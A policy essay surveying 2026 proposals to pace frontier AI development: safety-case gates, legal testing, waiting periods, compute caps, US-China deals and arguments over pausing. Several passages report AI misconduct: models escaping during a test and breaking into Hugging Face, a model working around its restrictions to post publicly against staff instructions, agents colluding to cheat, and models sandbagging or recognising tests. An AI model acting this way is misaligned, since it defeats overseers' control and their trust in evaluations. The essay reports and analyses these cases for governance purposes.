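Anthropic has since voluntarily moved the start of its next training run from November 2026 to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The delay gives the safety teams more time but may do little to slow progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that delaying a run by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities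 by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI kept a general stop rule but added an exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it confirms the risk has changed, announces the adjustment and judges that the overall danger will not rise meaningfully. Anthropic instead removed the general rule and listed particular cases in which it would wait. Either company can therefore loosen its restraint when a competitor is careless, even though the public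 most needs that restraint then.

### How a safety case works as a gate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It becomes a gate when someone other than its author can reject it and the rejection stops the work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument much like a safety case. The third of its eight claims about misalignment is that unnoticed, severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. The following table shows how Anthropic handles that claim and how a regulator could turn the same argument into a binding gate.

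| Part | Anthropic's process | A binding gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The same claim, for the model the company wants to train or use next |
| Evidence | Experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, a review of how the company trained these models, and an alignment assessment | The same evidence, plus any further tests the reviewer demands |
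| Reviewer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the trust that helps oversee the company | Auditors or a government agency independent of the company |
| Consequence of a weak case | The same two executives decide what to do about development and deployment | Work stops until the company answers the objections |

By Anthropic's own account, two of the four lines of evidence support calling this kind of misalignment "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they might justify the full claim of "very unlikely", but only if they are reasonably independent, so a reviewer would have to examine how they fit together.

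Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has this problem, and each line of evidence halves the odds. After four lines of evidence, the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. But if the model can recognize tests, and a misaligned model would have done just as well on two of them, only the other two results count, and the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes among the assessment's limitations.

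Another limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. This possibility is a problem for any step-by-step plan.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot veto the company's decision. The board and the trust must explicitly approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are creating much of the danger anyway.

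### Amodei's proposal for legal gates

GovAI describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's chief executive now wants US lawmakers to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

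The November essay outlines legislation based on five principles. These include embedded evaluators and a waiting period, but the gates are the requirements for assessment and testing and the government's power to block. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could then block a commercial release, a training run or internal use if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

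A gate only at release would miss models that never go on sale but can still help build their successors or, like the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, escape during a test. The bill Anthropic had pitched to lawmakers in October was narrower. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A court could apply a standard that definite, but a model can be dangerous well before harm is imminent. The word "unacceptable" covers those cases but leaves officials much more to decide.

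Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The US government may already be making such calls. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If the criteria are unknown, companies cannot prepare to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell whether an official blocked a model because it was dangerous.

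A testing requirement also depends on the testers having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. If CAISI were understaffed, developers could therefore release models before it had finished testing them. Lawmakers could instead make developers wait until the tests were finished, but then a shortage of government engineers would halt releases even if nobody had decided that a halt was justified.

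Under Amodei's outline, passing the gate would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. States could also go beyond the federal rules in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions, though he doubts that liability alone could keep AI safe.

### Gated progress between countries

A national gate does not bind companies abroad. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to solve this problem in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

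Verification starts with the data centers that train frontier models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that these centers would publish their activity, including their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Each country could then check whether the other was keeping to the deal, and independent researchers could look for dangerous practices. Data centers serving customers would stay private. The agreement would also prohibit rapid recursive self-improvement.

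Capability would continue to rise until the mid-2030s, when countries would hold it at "top-expert-dominating AI", which Lifland describes as able to automate nearly all white-collar work. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the scenario, report growth in economic output of about 85% by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still working by 2036–37. Countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power.

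The hold lasts until 2040, while researchers improve alignment. The closest thing to a standard for resuming is the goal Lifland gives for the group's work, which is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. People could still disagree about how much confidence is enough. Publishing the research would at least let people outside the companies and governments join that debate.

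Plan A allows far more than MIRI's treaty, but the people behind the two proposals hold fairly similar views. The AI Futures Project includes a stricter treaty, Plan S, as an alternative, and one author said in the discussion under the announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A".

Much of that discussion concerned whether publishing research would undermine the limits. One critic expected researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhumanly capable AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what they could share. An author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem if the US and Chinese governments both had the algorithm and each could run it without the other knowing. Plan A includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress, but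 it remains hard to combine openness with tight control over dangerous methods.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A or something similar a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. In the failures the authors imagine, monitoring often works, but officials approve safety cases whose risks they underestimate.

The scenario also puts international agreement before serious domestic regulation. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that the reverse order might be better in practice. Slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

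### Would the gate close in time?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Alek Westover (2026) argues in detail against relying on gates. Westover criticizes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that deploying a model is safe, and must halt development if it fails.

One objection is that such a system stops development too late. Westover compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is can find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Other countries also have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas stopping now would require a sacrifice and show that the company was serious. If the stop came unexpectedly near the danger point, there might be no time left to negotiate.

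Lawmakers could place the gate well before the point of danger. Amodei's would apply before training, well ahead of deployment. They could also require a margin, like the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's early policy. Anthropic abandoned that buffer when it could not work out how large it should be, which counts against requiring one. A regulator could still impose a generous buffer and accept that it would sometimes delay harmless models.

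Theft is a separate problem, because a company could discover dangerous methods and lose them to a hostile government without ever deploying a dangerous model. Westover thinks current security is too weak to prevent this. A gate could include security, as Amodei's risk assessments would. For models that can automate research, Anthropic likewise recommends security strong enough that even top-tier states could not cause catastrophe by stealing the weights. But methods are harder to protect than weights, because weights are large files on guarded computers and a researcher can simply remember a method. A gate would have to cover methods too, and companies would need that protection before they had a dangerous model to assess.

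Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also favor some companies, or hold a model back for too long. And since only deployment would trigger the review, companies might keep models to themselves and avoid running revealing tests, leaving the public with a false sense of security.

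Westover would start with limits that do not require judging each model, such as a cap on computing power for AI research or a six-month delay before new models can contribute to it. These limits also need judgment, because someone has to choose six months rather than two and later decide whether to relax the rule. Westover accepts this and wants governments to make "holistic judgements" about the right pace, based partly on risk assessments.

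Even so, a fixed delay requires less judgment than a gate. Once legislators have set the delay, inspectors mostly need to check dates, whereas auditors at a gate have to judge each model while its developer waits for permission. That favors fixed delays while the science of risk assessment is poor. But a fixed delay treats all models alike, so a dangerous one could pass simply because its developer had waited long enough.

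Lifland shares many of Westover's doubts but still thinks the government should be able to block models. Contested judgments are unavoidable for now, and Lifland would rather have public officials make them than companies, which would weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, written before Westover's critique, Leicht (2026) would combine limits on resources, safety gates and speed limits, partly because companies could fairly easily game a limit on resources. In such a combination, a fixed limit would give auditors more time to examine each model, and they could still stop one that was too dangerous to proceed at any speed.

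## The case for starting with interim measures and building the rest in parallel

Inspectors can enforce a fixed delay or a limit on computing power without first settling how dangerous a particular model is. Some people therefore propose starting with crude, temporary limits like these, so that at least some limits are in place early. Governments and companies would adopt them with the tools they already have and use the time gained to develop better ones. Safety research, inspection methods and laws would advance together during that time.

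### From emergency meeting to treaty

One emergency plan from 2026 opens with a "scramble" in which a US president becomes seriously worried about superintelligence and summons the heads of the AI companies and the top national security advisers to the White House. The author expects the next few weeks to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy managed over 13 days with about 15 advisers. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

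| Stage | Length | What governments do | How they check on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble | 2–4 weeks | Decide to act and reach a first deal | Whatever is already running |
| Interim deal | About 3 months | Restrict large data centers, to delay any model capable of recursive self-improvement | Spies, satellites, inspections and export records |
| Durable deal | Open-ended | Reliably prevent uncontrollable AI, with more countries and probably Congress involved | Tools built during the interim deal |
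| Safe superintelligence | Only if people want it | Allow it once developers know how to build it safely and enough people agree | The mature system |

The stages can overlap, except that the last has a strict entry condition, much like the boundary in MIRI's staged route to its treaty. Engineers would develop the checks for the durable deal while the interim deal was in force.

The president would rely mainly on executive powers at first, and would ask the leading US companies to sign a charter. The charter would state what the companies promised not to do and how they would prove their compliance to one another and to the government. Signing would be voluntary, but everyone could see which companies were keeping their promises.

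The limits would take effect shortly before recursive self-improvement got out of control, so development would continue until then. The author sees no political will for a pause today and thinks the AI built since 2022 has been worth having. Critics replied that stopping now is simpler than agreeing to stop later at the right moment.

The three-month timetable is also very tight, at a twentieth of the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. Unless the emergency made governments move far faster than usual, they would have to keep extending the interim deal.

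### Which technical work can wait

The plan's author thinks the United States should make a deal with China before high-assurance verification exists, meaning technical checks that would catch even a determined cheat. Some people want the verification built first. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, but the author would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold once a government committed itself. Money would also be plentiful. A thousandth of what the US government spent on COVID-19 relief, about $4.6 trillion, would be $4.6 billion.

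In the first few weeks, however, officials would use only tools they already understood and trusted. The author would therefore sort the work by when it is needed. Specialists could postpone chips with built-in enforcement, cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, and elaborate systems for countries to check each other. They should work now on satellite and heat monitoring of data centers, records of where chips go, inspection procedures, and software that attests to what a computer is running. Diplomats should also prepare now, for example by working out what each country would do if talks failed.

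This is a sensible way to divide up 100 people, but some of the postponed work might not speed up much with more money. Engineers need years to design, manufacture and install a new chip. If they started only when the interim deal did, the chip would arrive long after the three months ended. Software is easier to speed up. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter post that takes the opposite view of how much technical verification matters, gives the example of proving that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones. A prototype of that check could be ready for use soon after an emergency began, so it makes sense to build one beforehand.

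Some useful checks need hardly any technology. A large training run needs very fast connections between racks of chips, so an inspector could walk through a data center and confirm that the cables for those connections were missing. The inspector would learn almost nothing sensitive. The company could still use its chips to look for better algorithms, so the check would slow progress without stopping it. Supporters of the check would use the extra time to develop more thorough checks and persuade governments to accept them.

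### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a less dramatic way to begin. As a first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

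In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The November essay adds that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

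Because the order is flexible, an obstacle to one step need not delay the others. The White House has already completed a small part of the third step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although no US law yet limits the pace of development. But the steps support one another. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, so a limit agreed without them would be hard to trust.

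The flexibility also matters because Amodei thinks there is little time. In September he worried that a group of AI agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### Making new models wait

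A waiting period is a fixed time during which a new, stronger model may not be used to build its successors. Amodei's outline for legislation proposes one of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. Anthropic is trying a shorter one. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the capabilities of future models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

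To see how the rule works, suppose each new model does all the work of building the next one. The table shows how many generations a developer could complete in a year.

| Days needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters when a model takes six months to build. If AI cut the build time to five days, the same wait would prevent almost three-quarters of the generations that could otherwise be built. A 90-day wait would limit the developer to about four generations a year, however fast the research became. In practice the rule would slow development less, since developers could keep working with older models and human researchers during the wait.

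Legislators can therefore set a ceiling without knowing how quickly AI will improve itself. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would have little effect. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or give its successor goals like its own. The public would probably get to use each model before the company used it for AI research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

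To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company might describe research as testing, or release a string of small improvements, none of which clearly advanced the frontier. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to make these judgments with practice. They would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if the rule became too complicated or too easy to evade as a result.

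Companies could start with a short wait and lengthen it together. If an outsider began to pull ahead, the companies could shorten it again. That would be easier than restarting work after a complete halt.

### Capping the computing power for research

Another way to slow development is to limit the computing power that goes into it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 companies use at most 15% of their computing power for capabilities research. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In an example disclosure, the company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. A slower allocation lowers the research share to 19% and raises the customer share to 51%. The company keeps its chips and can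 still earn money from them.

The auditor has to weight the chips by how powerful they are. Suppose a company has 20,000 old chips and 10,000 new ones, each as powerful as three old ones, and uses 4,000 of the new ones for capabilities research. Those 4,000 chips provide 24% of its computing power, or 12,000 of 50,000 old-chip equivalents. But they are only 13% of its chips, so the company would appear to be complying if the auditor just counted chips.

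Governments have some experience with rules like this. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites a US export rule that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computing power appeals to regulators because they can measure it early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

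Sorting research by purpose is harder, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job that helps capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit they cannot draw a crisp line, but think its exact position matters little if companies cannot use exempt computing power for large gains in capability. Lifland and colleagues' publication rule for safety research would avoid much of this sorting, because a company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would start with a low minimum share for safety, such as 5%, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

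A cap on the share of computing power used for research also allows more research computing as a company grows. If the company in the example cut that share from 64% to 15%, and its total computing power then tripled every year, it would be back to its original amount of research computing in about 16 months. Larsen and Dean do not expect the cap to be enough. They estimate that it would gain about a year, which they would use to put in place something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

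Under the "if-then" version of pacing proposed by IFP, a think tank, analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. The government would wait until companies crossed one of those thresholds before encouraging them to move computing power and talent elsewhere, for instance into new applications. This would avoid slowing research that turned out to be harmless, but it shares some of the difficulty of a gate, because someone has to choose the threshold and notice when a company crosses it.

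### Should domestic limits or an international deal come first?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quoted the remark but still wanted the Trump administration to discuss pacing with China. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to talk about. President Xi visited Washington later that month, and Prescott (2026) complained in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the two governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action".

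If Bessent is right, any slowdown has to begin with a deal. *America First*, a newsletter post, questions this on the grounds that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If China could not overtake the United States, the US government could slow its own companies without waiting for China to agree.

Lifland and colleagues argue for starting with domestic measures in the United States, even though they would prefer an international agreement. China might follow the American example, since its government also wants AI to be safe. If it did not, US officials would still gain experience useful for a later deal. They could let companies speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. Slower development in the United States would also leave less for China to steal.

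The time gained from a domestic slowdown depends on how quickly China could catch up without new American models to learn from. Lifland and colleagues estimate about a year if the United States halted, and the scramble plan's estimate is 10 to 14 months. On either estimate, a domestic slowdown is an interim measure, though an international one could last for years or even decades.

The international deal is also much harder to arrange. The two countries would have to agree on auditors, and each might demand more access than it would willingly grant. Lifland and colleagues think that if the countries had prepared nothing, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because the other would not trust a subtler measure. They therefore want US companies to start trying out the limits now, so that tested limits are ready to extend abroad.

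China must also want the deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", a restriction of trade, to get a mutual agreement. A domestic slowdown would narrow the American lead, which might make a deal more acceptable to China, but it would also give away some of the restraint that American negotiators could have offered in exchange for Chinese concessions.

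### Building an off switch before deciding to use it

Governments can also build the means to stop AI development while they disagree about whether to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that countries would need to halt frontier AI together on demand. They expect a halt to be necessary eventually, but they think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to.

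The monitoring and enforcement needed for an off switch on AI development would have other uses, such as helping a government keep dangerous systems from terrorists. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy might support the off switch for that reason alone.

*Noahpinion's 23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) also favors preparing despite uncertainty, and adds a political reason. If AI disrupts people's lives and governments are unprepared, an angry public may push them into badly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centers.

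The scramble plan has governments build most of the machinery after an emergency begins, when money and staff are plentiful. An off switch is meant to be available on demand, so more of it must be built beforehand. Both approaches start with the same steps, since governments would need to know where the chips are. They differ over the expensive long-term engineering, and the right choice depends largely on how much warning governments will get.

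### Rules that last too long, check too little or fix bad terms

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. A government that could inspect every large data center and order it to stop would have great power over the economy, and officials might find reasons to keep that power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under their own preferred plan, and the plan's other main risks as low. They consider lock-in more likely if the US government races to build advanced AI itself.

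An expiry date is the obvious protection, since legislators would then have to vote to keep the rules. But a limit that ends too early is also dangerous, because companies might keep accumulating chips while it lasted and then use them all at once. Lifland and colleagues call this surplus "dry tinder". They worry about it more with international agreements, which last longer, and it is the reason Plan A includes a way for countries to destroy each other's computing power if the deal collapses. A gentler solution would be for a strict limit to expire into a looser one, such as a 90-day wait that falls back to 14 days unless legislators renew it.

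Weak checks could also make people feel safer than they are. A company might publish a reassuring breakdown of its computing power that leaves out a data center. This is partly why Larsen and Dean want auditors to account for all of a company's computing power. Governments can reduce the problem further by claiming only what a check can support. An inspector who finds no fast cables can report that nobody is using the building for a large training run, but not that AI progress has slowed.

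Officials can test that second claim separately by measuring what new models can do. If capabilities keep rising as fast as before, either the limit is too loose or someone is evading it. Companies might train their models to do badly on such tests, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this. For example, auditors could give a model extra training on the tested tasks and see whether its scores jump.

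Haste is harder to guard against. Negotiators with a few weeks to write a deal might choose the wrong threshold for data centers, or let companies stockpile chips because nobody thought to forbid it. The scramble plan predicts that some of these early choices will be difficult to reverse, and recommends drafting the options now, including how a country could leave the deal and who would decide when to end it. A short-term first deal also limits the damage, provided negotiators reopen its terms instead of just renewing them.

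A president may not call the meeting even if specialists have prepared for it. If the warning comes late or leaders ignore it, the large increase in money and staff will not come, and the specialists who postponed their long-term work will have lost years. Waiting periods and computing caps carry less of this risk because companies can try them without an emergency.

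## The case for learning through continued development

Some people in AI think developers learn how to make a system safe by building it and watching it in use, and that monitoring tools and laws improve in the same way. They doubt that anyone building inspection tools before an emergency can know what it will require. If they are right, nobody can finish a phase of safety work in advance, because many of the problems appear only in systems that do not exist yet.

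### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. The company releases AI systems in steps, studies how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement OpenAI published in early 2025, explains why. The company once expected toy systems to give way to world-changing ones at a single moment. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld the language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, where developers can learn from each one about the next, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

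Under the policy, if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might test it only in controlled settings, offer it only to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model. OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, although its approach depends on those lessons carrying over.

Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that the statement favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI's staff essay *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* questions whether continuous progress is any safer, since progress can follow a predictable trend and still be extremely fast, and OpenAI itself expects AI to start transforming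 the world within a few years. The essay also treats uncertainty as a reason to wait. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, the company that wants to build it should have to show that it won't, and that science does not oblige anyone to run the experiment.

OpenAI has since published better evidence for its approach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff made limited, monitored use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. In one case, staff told it to post some results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post, and the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to make one. Earlier models had given up when they met such limits, so studying those models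 would probably not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

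This is good evidence for building a model and using it cautiously inside the company. It is weaker evidence for public release, since OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model. OpenAI also couldn't completely undo the mistake. It quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited its method. No harm came of that, but a dangerous method would have been just as hard to take back.

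### What would you do with the extra time?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks such proposals "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good answer for what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

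Amodei now supports pacing for the same reason. Today's models can do these things, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. A delay is therefore most useful when researchers can still learn a lot from existing models and the next ones might be dangerous.

But someone could make the 2023 argument in any year, since next year's models will nearly always be better evidence about their successors than this year's are. Someone eventually has to decide that models have become informative enough. Amodei offers a judgment on this but no test, and the developers who make such judgments also sell the models.

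The argument also applies mainly to safety foundations. Researchers in 2023 could not have run many useful experiments on deceptive agents, but governments could have spent the time locating chips, training inspectors and hiring engineers for a regulator, none of which required a smarter model.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects any new technology. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but people cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

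Supporters of continued development can point to how little people foresee. OpenAI's alarm over GPT-2 looks rather like the commission's worry about dust. A legislature that wrote detailed AI rules in 2019 would probably have focused on fake text, and would not have thought of agents that secretly help each other cheat on a test.

Supporters of a halt can point out that people quickly come to depend on a technology. For instance, ControlAI's rule against AIs improving other AIs would have been much easier to adopt in 2024 than it is now.

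Collingridge recommended decisions that people could correct, where mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to fix, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Limited internal use meets this standard fairly well if the developer watches closely and can withdraw the model. Publishing a model's weights meets it poorly because nobody can recall the copies. But the advice does not help with a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it, which is the kind MIRI worries about most.

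Governments can also learn by doing. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that they start with transparency rules, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. They would use what they learned to build a market for independent assessment, then write narrow rules to fix the problems assessors found. In a reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, an advocate of a global pause asks what happens if the assessors find a system too dangerous. Leicht does not specify those later rules, so his plan has no ready answer.

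Governments may also learn too narrowly. In a ChinaTalk interview that summer, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht said that US policy had become "dramatically over-indexed on cyber" because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. Giving defenders early access to such a model lets them repair software before attackers can exploit it. The same policy would do little about a model that was good at designing pathogens, since nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

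### Would AI development restart after a pause?

Leicht's main argument against a pause is that the present situation is unusually favorable and might not return. Several private companies lead the field, democracies control most of the supply chain, and there is little spare computing power for a sudden leap. Leicht expects a pause to scare off investors and send chips and talented people elsewhere. Development would then resume, perhaps under government control or outside the democracies. Leicht also worries about restarting after China has caught up in chipmaking.

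Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, had the opposite worry: "Once you pause, you don't unpause." Schneider was thinking mainly of a pause to protect jobs, which voters might never want to lift. Leicht agreed about limits on AI in the workplace, but still thought pausing development would more likely lead to a crash in investment.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that a pause buys time to improve the current situation, whereas Leicht treats it like drawing a new one at random. It adds that Leicht's list of favorable conditions omits that nobody has solved alignment. Leicht called the point about buying time fair, but doubted that today's AI companies would survive a pause in their present form. Other people would still know that advanced AI was possible, and some would look for ways to build it without inspectors seeing.

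MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that humanity must build superintelligence now or never. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if nobody ever built it, and that the real alternative to rushing is "taking the time to do the job properly". A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* expects people to want to lift a pause once they have good reason to trust the AIs. This is plausible for people who want the benefits of AI, but they might not agree on when they have good enough reason.

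Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people give up on slowing AI too easily. In notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak highlights Grace's contrast between the enormous ambition of AI research and people's timid ideas for restraining it. Companies that can plan to build machines that outthink humanity should also be able to plan an orderly restart.

There is a modest precedent for halting research and later resuming it. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments, and by 1976 US researchers were working under new safety guidelines. But that pause was short, and no industry worth trillions of dollars depended on the experiments. It would be much harder to find a precedent for a halt lasting decades. Governments could make a restart more likely by agreeing on its conditions when the halt begins.

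Leicht thinks a bad pause, passed in a hurry, is more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers without a supporting treaty. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that the moratorium bill in Congress would also ban chip exports to countries without comparable protections. Leicht doubts that export controls are enough, because supply chains can move and other countries already have chips.

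Leicht objects to an indefinite halt, but said in the ChinaTalk interview that a coordinated slowdown could be good if it moved some computing power from training stronger models to wider use of existing ones. That would preserve much of what Leicht likes about the present situation, since companies would still have customers and investors.

### The jump after a pause

Another argument against pausing is that it would build up a surplus of chips, which Lifland and colleagues call "dry tinder" and which is more often called a compute overhang. Suppose the largest training run normally triples in size every year, and governments forbid larger runs for three years. If companies keep buying chips at the usual rate, their first run after the pause could be 27 times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, they would first have built models with 3 and 9 times the computing power,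 which researchers could have studied.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that when capabilities jump, researchers have less time to evaluate what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. It attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misalignment to such jumps, and opposes a pause largely because a pause would make them more likely.

The size of the jump depends on what companies do during the pause. If investment collapsed and computing power grew by only 20% a year, the first training run after the pause would be about 1.7 times as large as the last one before it, instead of 27 times. The crash that Leicht predicts would therefore prevent most of the hardware overhang, so opponents of a pause can't count both harms in full. Better algorithms could still produce a jump.

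Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they let the largest run triple every six months, companies would need 18 months to reach the 27-fold increase and would still build the models in between. At Plan A's limit of one doubling a year, the same increase would take almost five years. A gradual lift only works if inspectors can still enforce a limit at the end of the pause, when companies have the most to gain by breaking it.

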